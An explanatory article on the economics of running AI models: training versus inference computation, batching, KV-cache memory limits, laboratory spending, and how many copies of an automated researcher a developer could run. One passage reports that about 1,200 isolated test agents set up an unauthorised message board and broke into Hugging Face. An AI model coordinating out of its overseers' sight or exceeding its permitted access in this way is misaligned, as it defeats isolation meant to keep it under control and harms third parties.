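# The cost of running AI models, the number of copies that can be run, and the deployment of automated researchers

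## What does it mean to run a copy of a trained model?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Building one takes months of computation on specialised chips. Running it afterwards takes far less, and its developer can run many copies at once, for different people and on different work, without building it again. By contrast, a hospital that wants a second surgeon must find another person who has completed a surgeon's education. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Leading companies aim to automate AI research as a whole. If a model can do a researcher's work, the number of copies a company can run, and what each one costs, directly affect how fast AI develops.

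### What training produces

A model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit in a large network affects the units in the next layer. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek stores most of them in a compact format that uses half a byte each. At that size, the full set takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, which would fit on a good laptop's disk but far exceeds its working memory.

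Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. For every token, the chips do a series of multiplications and additions with the model's parameters. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion of these active parameters, about 3 per cent of its total. This design, called a "mixture of experts", splits parts of the network into parallel blocks, and a small routing component picks a few blocks for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an older and smaller model that has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. It does as much arithmetic per token as a 13-billion-parameter model, but the chips must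 hold all 47 billion parameters in memory because the next token may need any of the blocks.

Training sets the parameters in two stages. In the first, pre-training, software runs the network over an enormous body of text and has it predict each next token. Where a prediction is inaccurate, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, states that pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

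Pre-training produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not yet do what a user asks. Post-training, the second stage, makes it much better at this. Developers first train the model further on chosen examples of good answers (fine-tuning). They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to favor whatever scored well. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the grading by checking the answer or running the code. DeepSeek post-trained its model less directly, by first training separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, and then training a single model to imitate them all.

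After training, ordinary use does not change a model's parameters. When a developer updates the model, a new set of parameters replaces the old one.

### Copies, replicas and agents

Inference means running a trained model. Someone supplies text, such as a question. Software splits the text into tokens, and chips run them through the model's parameters to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the step with the longer text. A 600-word answer takes about 800 such steps. The question, any documents supplied with it, and the answer so far make up the context. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts contexts of up to a million tokens.

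Since all output comes from this one repeated step, a model can spend more steps on a problem before it gives an answer. Developers now train models to do this by writing out intermediate reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle before arriving at the coffee bean. The extra steps require extra computation for every query.

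A copy of a model is one stream of work with its own context. Starting a copy adds only its text and some intermediate results computed from that text to the chips' memory. It doesn't create another file of parameters or require another machine.

Suppose a software company has 200 open bugs and rents a server with a model's parameters loaded on its chips. The loaded parameters and the chips that hold them are together called a replica. The company starts 200 copies on the replica, each with a different bug report at the start of its context. The chips use the same parameters to compute the next token for all 200 copies in the same step, which engineers call batching. One copy may be halfway through rewriting a payment module while another is still reading a crash log. If the server is full and the company wants to work on 400 bugs at once, it loads the parameters on a second server as well,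 and then has two replicas and 400 copies. When a copy finishes its bug, the company deletes its context and uses the space for the next copy.

In practice, a replica can be quite compact. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model running on a single server of Nvidia H20 chips. With one copy on the server, output reached 271 tokens a second, or about 200 English words. Operators wouldn't normally devote a whole server to one copy, but the figure shows roughly how fast a single stream can run.

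A copy works as an agent when it is connected to tools such as a code editor and a test suite, and can change files, run the tests, read the results and try again. A copy that only answers one question about a bug is not an agent. An automated researcher is an agent that can do research that would otherwise take a skilled person. The term covers a wide range of independence, from a system that runs experiments a person has designed to one that chooses its own questions, so anyone making a claim about automated researchers needs to say how much people supervise them. Chan and colleagues cite an early proof of concept near the independent end, a system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though only to the modest standard of a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

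Copies with separate contexts do not automatically share what they discover. If copy 17 finds that the test suite is broken, that discovery exists only as text in its own context, and the other 199 will not learn of it unless someone passes the text on or the copies have a way to communicate. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which agents set up their own channel without permission. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, and the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

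Writers often use "instance", some to mean a replica and others to mean a copy. The research institute Epoch AI puts the hardware for one instance at a few dozen chips, which fits a replica. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a future model running as "millions of instances", each free to act on an unrelated task, so he is counting copies. A reader who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor equal to the number of copies one replica serves, which is 200 in the case of the bugs.

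### Fixed cost and per-use cost

Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays once, whether the model goes on to answer one question or a trillion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is a per-use cost, incurred for every token.

Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and one cent to run for each answer. After *n* answers, the average cost per answer is $300 million divided by *n*, plus one cent. At a million answers, the average is a little over $300, nearly all of it from training. At 30 billion answers, training and inference each contribute one cent, and beyond that point the developer has spent more on running the model than on training it. With heavy use, the training cost per answer becomes negligible, but each answer still costs one cent to run. Popular models do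 reach the point where total spending on inference exceeds the cost of training. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) notes that although a single inference costs far less than training, inference over a model's lifetime often costs much more in total.

The fixed cost of training is worth paying because the parameters do not wear out and one person's use of them does not limit anyone else's. Economists call such a good non-rival, and a recipe is another example. Chips are rival, because a chip busy with one company's bugs has less time for anyone else's. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, chips that are training a larger model are unavailable to run what it calls "digital workers", so a bigger training run means fewer workers while it lasts. Once the run ends, a developer that owns its chips can use them for inference. A developer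 that rented its chips and spent all its money on training would have nothing to run the model on, though it could probably find investors if the model had just proved able to do valuable research.

A second copy of a trained model needs no further training. A second cardiologist, by contrast, needs about as many years of school, medical training and supervised practice as the first, because the first can pass on knowledge only by teaching. Epoch AI calls this property of models "train-once-deploy-many" and points out that it justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could come to endanger civilisation, draws the same contrast but cautions that each additional copy still needs computation, memory and energy, and that nobody should assume it reproduces a human expert's judgment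 or experience.

Epoch AI argues that doubling a developer's chips can more than double the output of its models. In its derivation, *T* is the computation used to train a model and *I* is the computation used to run it. The derivation assumes that doubling *I* doubles output, since twice as many copies can run. It also assumes that a model trained with ten times the computation needs 10^*c* times less inference for the same output. Output is then proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is about 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is 1, doubling the chips and using them to double both *T* and *I* quadruples output. By comparison, doubling a human workforce without adding to its knowledge roughly doubles its output.

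Epoch AI acknowledges that both assumptions have limits. Developers can trade training against inference only over a few orders of magnitude. The assumption that twice as many copies produce twice the output is reasonable when the copies serve unrelated customers, but much less so when they all work on one scientific problem.

### From copies to researchers

These facts support an argument that many people in the field take seriously. Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run a great many copies. If the model is good enough to do research, the company gains as many AI researchers as its chips can run, almost at once and with no further training, and it can set them to work on making better AI. Chan and colleagues think that if AI systems reach expert level in AI research at running costs comparable to today's, one leading developer's current chips could run the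 equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

The argument could fail at that condition if each copy costs too much to run. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if developers reach new abilities mainly by having models compute for longer on each task. If each task takes 100 times the inference, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks, and the price of each may rise up to a hundredfold. Developers might then be able to run only a few copies of the first models that can do a researcher's job, and each copy might cost more than the researcher. Epoch AI's reply, *how persistent is the inference cost burden*, accepts that inference costs recur with every use but doubts that they stay high, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability has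 been falling fast. Both can be right if inference costs are high for each new model and then fall.

The argument also depends on how capable each copy is, because running more copies is a poor substitute for ability. Standard economic models of research treat everyone's effort as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible, with good reason. If a model cannot do some necessary part of the research, running more copies leaves that part undone, since copies share the same parameters and so tend to share the same blind spots. Current systems still have such gaps. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced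 researchers can complete, though the tasks take them hours or days.

Even if copies are cheap and capable, each additional one might contribute less to research than the one before. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse assume that AI research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, though they acknowledge room for disagreement. Economists who model research usually include some loss from duplication, because people working in parallel try the same things. Tadepalli also includes this loss, so in his model doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Chips and training time also limit progress. AI experiments need some of the same chips that the copies run on, and a training run for a leading model can last three months or more, regardless of the number of automated researchers.

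## Why does training cost so much more than a single query?

Training costs much more than a single query mainly because it processes trillions of tokens, compared with perhaps a thousand in an answer. The model does much the same arithmetic on each token in both cases, but training takes about three times as much of it. Two short formulas are enough to estimate both costs.

### Where the 2 and the 6 come from

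Let *N* be the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. To process a token, the chips multiply each active parameter by a number from the previous layer and add the product to a running total. These two operations make 2 FLOP per parameter, or about 2*N* FLOP per token. This computation is called a forward pass, and a model needs one for each token it generates.

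Training adds a backward pass, in which the software works from the last layer to the first to calculate how each parameter should change. Suppose a parameter *w* received the input *x*, and the software has already calculated how much the prediction error would change if the output of *w* changed slightly. Call that number *g*. The chips multiply *g* by *x* to find how *w* should change, and add the result to a total for that parameter. They also multiply *g* by *w* to find how the error depends on the previous layer, and add that to another total, which the software uses to continue backwards. These two multiplications and two additions make 4 FLOP per parameter, so the whole step, including the forward pass, takes 6. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for writing code, derives the factor in the same way. Over *D* tokens, training takes about 6*ND* FLOP.

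Dividing 6*ND* by 2*N* gives 3*D*, so a training run takes as much arithmetic as generating three times the number of training tokens, whatever the model's size. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and the arithmetic that took would be enough to generate about 100 trillion.

Training a model with 280 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens, for example, takes 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13), or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × (2.8 × 10^11) × 1,000, or 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP, so training takes as much computation as about 36 billion such answers. Reading the question also takes about 2*N* FLOP per token, so summarizing a 50,000-token contract in 1,000 tokens takes about 51 times as much computation as writing the summary alone.

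The ratio of training to a single answer is smaller in dollars than in FLOP. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the operations a chip completes in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. They use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for Nvidia's H800 chip and assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of it. At 25 per cent and $2 an hour, the example run costs about $45 million. Chips achieve less of their peak speed when they generate text, because each new token depends on the one before, whereas training can process many known tokens at once. At 10 per cent, the answer costs about a third of a cent, so the training run costs about 14 billion times as much.

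### The square-root rule

Villalobos and Atkinson compared language models published since 2012 and found that the computation for one inference is usually close to the square root of the computation for training. Their formulas treat one inference as a single forward pass (2*N*), so the rule applies to the computation for one token, not a whole answer.

The rule follows from how developers choose *D*. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. To find the best combination, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that the amount of training text should double whenever the model doubles in size. The researchers then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier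 model with 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and each of its tokens took about a quarter as much computation to generate. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and that ratio became the standard rule of thumb.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why the best ratio of training tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget. Researchers describe the remaining prediction error of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens as *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β. No amount of training removes *E*, but the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. If the budget fixes *ND*, the total error is smallest where α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. Experiments put α and β close together, at around 0.35. When they are equal, the condition reduces to (*D*/*N*)^α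 = *B*/*A*, which does not depend on the budget. With both exponents at 0.35, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to *B* being about 2.85 times *A*.

If *D* is 20*N*, training takes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², operations, and the square root of that is about 11*N*. One token takes 2*N*, so the square-root rule overestimates it by a factor of five or six, which is a small error when the training computation is a number with 26 digits. The rule fails badly for a 1,000-token answer, because the answer in the worked example takes about 125 times the square root of the training computation.

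The rule does capture the effect of growth well. A hundred times as much training computation is enough to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, and generating each token then takes only ten times as much computation. The gap between a training run and a query therefore widens as models grow, and so does the number of copies that a training cluster can run.

Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as deliberate overtraining, which produces a smaller model that is cheap to run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 670 training tokens per active parameter, and running it for one token takes only about a thirtieth of the square root of its pre-training computation. Counting all 1.6 trillion of its parameters gives about 21 training tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla experiments used models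 in which every parameter is active for every token, so they don't show which count to use for a mixture of experts.

### Where the formulas strain

The 2*N* formula counts only computation that uses the parameters. A language model also compares each token with the tokens before it, an operation called attention, which takes more computation as the context gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) adds a term for attention equal to 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. In a model of standard proportions, this term as a fraction of 2*N* equals the context length divided by 12 times the width.

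In a model with a width of 10,000, attention over a context of 1,200 tokens adds a negligible 1 per cent to the computation per token. A context of 120,000 tokens doubles the computation per token, and a million tokens would raise it more than ninefold. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), could leave attention out of its estimates because it typically accounted for less than 10 per cent of the computation. Leaving it out is no longer safe for an agent that reads a whole code base, although many recent models use forms of attention that need less computation because they compare each token with only part of the earlier text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the correction for attention is inversely proportional to the cube root of the parameter count, so the same context adds half as much, proportionally, to a model eight times as large.

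The factor of 6 can also be too low. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as one more forward pass, which raises the total from 6*ND* to 8*ND*.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the formulas, because much of it is inference. The model first generates attempts, at 2*N* FLOP per token, and after they are graded, the software trains on them, at 6*N* FLOP per token. If the model generates *G* tokens and the software trains on each of them once, reinforcement learning adds 8*NG* FLOP. The whole training run then uses as much compute as generating 3*D* + 4*G* tokens. Generation makes up a larger share of the compute if the software discards many attempts without training on them.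 Some methods also run separate models to score the attempts, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes these models in its accounting.

Generation makes up a quarter of the arithmetic in the simple case, but takes nearly half the chip time if chips reach 10 per cent of their peak speed when generating and 25 per cent when training. Nobody outside the labs knows the true percentages well. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning as a whole in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. The uncertainty matters more than it used to, since OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, so the number of pre-training tokens is a weaker guide to the cost of recent models.

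### One query and all queries

A popular model can reach 36 billion answers quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), around a billion people use OpenAI's products. If each of them asked for five 1,000-token answers a day, the total would pass 36 billion in about a week.

A developer that expects such demand should consider the cost of inference before deciding how to train. One argument that training and inference should cost about the same over a model's life starts from the fact that a developer can often trade one cost for the other. For instance, a smaller model trained on more text can reach the same ability as a larger one, but costs more to train and less to run. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each such technique to cut the cost of either training or inference by about a factor of ten and raise the other by somewhat more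 than a factor of ten.

Suppose that multiplying the training budget by any factor divided the cost of serving by the same factor. A developer plans to spend $10 million on training and $90 million on serving. If it spends $20 million on training, serving falls to $45 million and the total drops from $100 million to $65 million. At $30 million each, the total is $60 million. At $45 million for training, serving falls to $20 million and the total rises back to $65 million. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal. If an operation costs the same in training and serving, this happens when the model generates about 3*D* tokens over its life. A developer that expects to generate far more than that should train a smaller model for longer.

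The equal split depends on how much extra training computation it takes to reduce inference computation. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate from the Chinchilla results that about 16 times more training computation can cut inference computation to a fifth. If that average rate applied across the whole range, the cheapest plan would spend a little under 60 cents on training for every dollar on inference. The developer must also estimate demand before training, and the model may be its main product for only a few months. The argument also assumes that the developer wants to reach a given level of ability at the lowest cost, but a company that wants the best model on the market may train the largest one it can.

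### How laboratories divide their computation

The comparison so far leaves out most of what developers spend to produce a model. Before a final training run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic training data, and trains models that it never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of it. For two much smaller Chinese companies, they combined the spending in stock-market filings with estimates of the computation behind each released model, which gave shares of 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model and others in its family, the share would be about 12 per cent, though this understates the true share because the R&D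 total still includes work on video.

At OpenAI's 2024 spending proportions, developing the model in the worked example would cost over $450 million, including $45 million for the final run. That total fits better with the hundreds of millions of dollars that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for developing a leading system. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, through failed jobs and waiting.

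Denain and Wu also point out that a competitor that learns from the leaders which ideas work could skip much of the experimentation. If so, companies behind the frontier would be expected to spend a larger share of their R&D computation on final runs. MiniMax may fit this prediction, but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is correct.

Serving models to users is the other large cost. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated OpenAI's finances from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. They counted all of the company's products because OpenAI does not publish costs for each model. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. That did not cover the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release, and GPT-5.2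 then replaced the model. They acknowledge that the choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary, since some of the research behind GPT-5 was older and some of the $5 billion will benefit later models.

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* draws on the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. The table compares Anthropic's figures with OpenAI's. Anthropic's serving costs include Tom's Hardware's upper estimate for free users, so its R&D figures are lower bounds.

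| Company and period | R&D computation | Serving users | Serving as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2.4 billion | about a third |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | about $8.8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | at most $1.14 billion | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at most 34% |

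OpenAI's spending shifted towards serving, while Anthropic's shifted away from it even though Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the two periods. This is partly because a chip shortage kept Anthropic from supplying all the computation its customers wanted, which limited how much it spent on serving them. Its capacity is growing quickly. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than for the whole first half.

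The equal-spending argument concerns the training of the model that users receive, not all of R&D, so OpenAI's near-even split in 2025 is not evidence that the company follows it. In 2024, OpenAI spent about five times as much on serving as on final training runs. It might have saved money with smaller models trained for longer, or the exchange rate might have been worse than one for one. We can't tell which from a single year's accounts, because the runs OpenAI paid for in 2024 produced models that people used mostly in 2025, when demand was much higher.

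The R&D column also includes inference, because Anthropic counts the computation for its staff's use of Claude as R&D, along with training and experiments. It does not publish how much goes to each. A laboratory that ran thousands of automated researchers would record their cost in the same column.

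## How do the same chips run many copies at once?

A chip can run many copies at once because it fetches a model's parameters from memory only once per step, however many copies are in the batch. With a single copy, the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for the parameters to arrive, so a few hundred more copies add little to the cost. Memory limits the number of copies because each one also needs room for its own context.

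### Loading, reading and writing

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta publishes for download, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. To start a replica, the operator copies the parameters into HBM, where they stay while the replica runs. Copying them from the server's ordinary memory takes about a quarter of a second.

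The processor itself has room for only about 50 megabytes, too little to hold the parameters, so it has to fetch them from HBM again each time it runs the model.

When a request arrives, the chip first processes the prompt, a phase called prefill. Prefill is efficient because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and use each parameter it fetches for all of them. At its peak speed, an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B processes a 2,000-token prompt in about 32 milliseconds.

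Prefill also creates the key-value (KV) cache. In every layer of the network, the chip computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When it performs attention for a new token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and combines the values of the tokens that match best. The keys and values of past tokens don't change, so the chip stores them instead of reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

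The chip then generates the answer in a phase called decode, normally one token per pass through the model. A 500-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B takes at least 2.4 seconds to generate, about 75 times as long as the prompt took to process, even though the prompt had four times as many tokens. *SLIM* (2026) reports that decode took most of the time on Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, even with the largest batches and longest prompts tested.

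Agents have much more to read, because every file they open and every test log they receive becomes part of their context. Operators therefore save an agent's KV cache between steps, so that the chips process only the new text. *InferenceX Articles*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a benchmark the firm built from recorded sessions of coding agents. The median request is 140,000 tokens long, and saved caches could in theory cover about 99 per cent of a typical request. In practice the share can be lower. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) that 56 per cent of the input tokens to its service came from saved caches over one day in February 2025.

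### The balance point

An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 terabytes a second from HBM. To write one token with Llama 3.1 8B, it must read 16 gigabytes of parameters, which takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes 0.016 milliseconds. A single copy can therefore write at most about 210 tokens a second, and it uses the chip's arithmetic units about 0.3 per cent of the time.

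If a second copy joins, the chip still fetches the parameters once, and the arithmetic time rises to 0.032 milliseconds. Total output doubles and neither copy slows down. Each further copy adds output in the same way until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the batch size at that point as *pC*/2*B*, where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *C* is the chip's speed in FLOP/s and *B* is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For an H100 with two-byte parameters, this is 295, or about 300 copies. Beyond that, every extra copy slows down all the others and total output stays the same.

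The number of parameters cancels out of the formula, so the balance point is the same for a much larger model, as long as every parameter is active for every token. The balance point also varies little between recent chips. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates 281 for Nvidia's B200 and 247 for AMD's MI300X.

### How the KV cache limits the number of copies

The formula ignores the KV cache, which in practice often matters more than the parameters. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores 8 keys and 8 values in each of its 32 layers, and each key or value is a list of 128 two-byte numbers. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates the total as 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 131,072 bytes per token. At that rate, a context of 1,000 tokens takes up 0.13 gigabytes and one of 128,000 tokens takes up 17 gigabytes, more than the model itself.

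An H100 has 64 gigabytes of memory left after loading the parameters, enough for 488,000 tokens of context. That is 488 copies with 1,000 tokens each, or only 3 with 128,000. The 295 copies at the balance point fit only if their contexts average less than about 1,650 tokens, roughly the length of a long news article.

The cache also takes time to read. Each copy has its own cache, and the chip must read all of it to write that copy's next token. The table shows this for one H100 rented at $2 an hour, assuming it reads memory at its full rated speed. Erdil assumes that chips reach 75 per cent of that speed in practice.

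| Copies | Context of each (tokens) | Memory read per step | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16 GB | 208 | 208 | $2.70 |
| 295 | 1,000 | 55 GB | 61 | 18,000 | $0.03 |
| 30 | 16,000 | 79 GB | 42 | 1,270 | $0.44 |
| 3 | 128,000 | 66 GB | 50 | 150 | $3.70 |

Even with short contexts, 295 copies produce less than a third of the 62,000 tokens a second they would produce if reading the caches took no time. With the longest contexts, batching hardly helps, and three copies together produce fewer tokens a second than one copy with a short context.

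Singh concludes that decode is limited by memory "everywhere that matters". This is right for models like Llama. The chip does only about four operations for each byte it reads from Llama 3.1 8B's cache, while an H100 could do 295 in the time it takes to read that byte. The ratio of operations to bytes is the same at any batch size because each copy has its own cache.

But the ratio depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024 with 671 billion parameters, compresses the keys and values of each layer into one much shorter list. This saves memory, but the chip has to do several times more arithmetic on what it reads. Erdil finds that arithmetic, rather than memory, often becomes the limit for such models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

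Developers have quickly made the cache much smaller. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer total parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token for a newer model, which stores each number in the cache in half a byte and shares stored keys and values across several layers. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much. The next table compares how many copies with long contexts would fit in 500 gigabytes, roughly the memory an eight-chip H100 server has left after loading a 70-billion-parameter model.

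| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Copies in 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 66 GB | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 328 KB | 42 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9 GB | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.11 GB | about 4,400 |

The last row leaves out a fixed-size cache that the model keeps for the most recent tokens. It also counts only how many copies fit in memory, and 4,400 copies on one server would run slowly. Still, the limit of 7 or 11 long-context agents per server applies to particular models and is largely gone in newer ones.

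Better software also makes room for more copies. Early serving programs reserved memory for the longest answer a copy might write, and Singh reports that this wasted 60 to 80 per cent of the cache space. Current programs allocate memory in small blocks as the text grows, which cuts the waste to below 4 per cent. They can also store a single cache for text that many copies share. If 200 copies of Llama 3.1 8B start from the same 100,000 tokens of a company's code, they can share one 13-gigabyte cache instead of storing 2.6 terabytes of duplicates. This saves space but not time, because the chip still reads the shared cache separately for each copy.

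### Speed against cost

A large model needs several chips just to hold its parameters. An operator can add more chips to make each copy faster, because each chip then reads a smaller part of the model at every step. But the chips must combine their partial results several times per layer, and each exchange takes at least a few microseconds, however little data they send.

Erdil's model adds up the time for arithmetic, memory reads, network transfers and these fixed delays. A chip can do arithmetic while it reads memory, so the model includes only the longer of those two times. It then searches for the number of chips and the batch size that give the highest speed at each cost per token.

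A simplified calculation, which leaves out data transfer time, shows why extra chips stop helping. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes and has 80 layers, each requiring four exchanges between chips. On 8 H100s, each token takes 5.3 milliseconds of reading the weights and 1.2 of waiting for exchanges, which gives about 155 tokens a second. On 26 chips, reading falls to 1.6 milliseconds and waiting rises to 2.6, for 234 tokens a second. On 100 chips, reading takes 0.4 milliseconds, but waiting takes 5.8 and the speed drops to about 160. This copy runs fastest on 26 chips, and buying more would not speed it up.

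At the best number of chips, the time per token grows with the cube root of the model's size in bytes divided by the memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth cuts the time by only about 20 per cent. A larger model is also slower because it usually has more layers and so more exchanges. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, the two effects together make the time per token grow with the square root of the parameter count, so a model with four times as many parameters generates tokens half as fast.

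Measurements fit this rule well. Google's best times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. Erdil cautions against reading too much into the match, because the simple version of the rule omits several effects that happen to cancel out.

Tests by SemiAnalysis also suggest that delays matter more than bandwidth when a copy runs alone. A server with eight B200 chips can read memory fast enough to write about 3,000 tokens a second with GLM-5, a large Chinese model, if it stores the parameters at half a byte each. The best result with conventional software was 256 tokens a second. A program called TileRT reached 494, even with one-byte parameters, by compiling the whole decoding process into one continuously running program. TileRT serves only one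 copy per server.

In practice, the cost per token varies far more with speed than the simplified version implies, which is that the fastest possible speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. The range is wider because larger batches mean more data to send between chips, and an operator that wants high speed has to keep batches small. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed of each copy about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut the total output per chip from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200 and made each token about thirty times more expensive.

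DeepSeek runs its service near the low-cost, low-speed end of the range. It reports that a server with eight H800 chips, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market, produced 14,800 tokens a second in total, and each copy produced 20 to 22. This implies that each server ran about 700 copies, with an average context of about 5,000 tokens. At the other extreme, NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* gives results for a single user on eight chips. That copy produced 275 tokens a second, which is 13 times as fast as each of DeepSeek's copies but less than a fiftieth of the DeepSeek server's total output.

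The choice affects how long an automated researcher takes to finish a piece of work. A line of reasoning a million tokens long takes 11 hours at 25 tokens a second and a little over an hour at 260. A laboratory could run most of its copies slowly and cheaply and reserve fast ones for work that other tasks are waiting on. Some companies already sell faster output from the same model at a higher price.

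### Techniques that change the numbers

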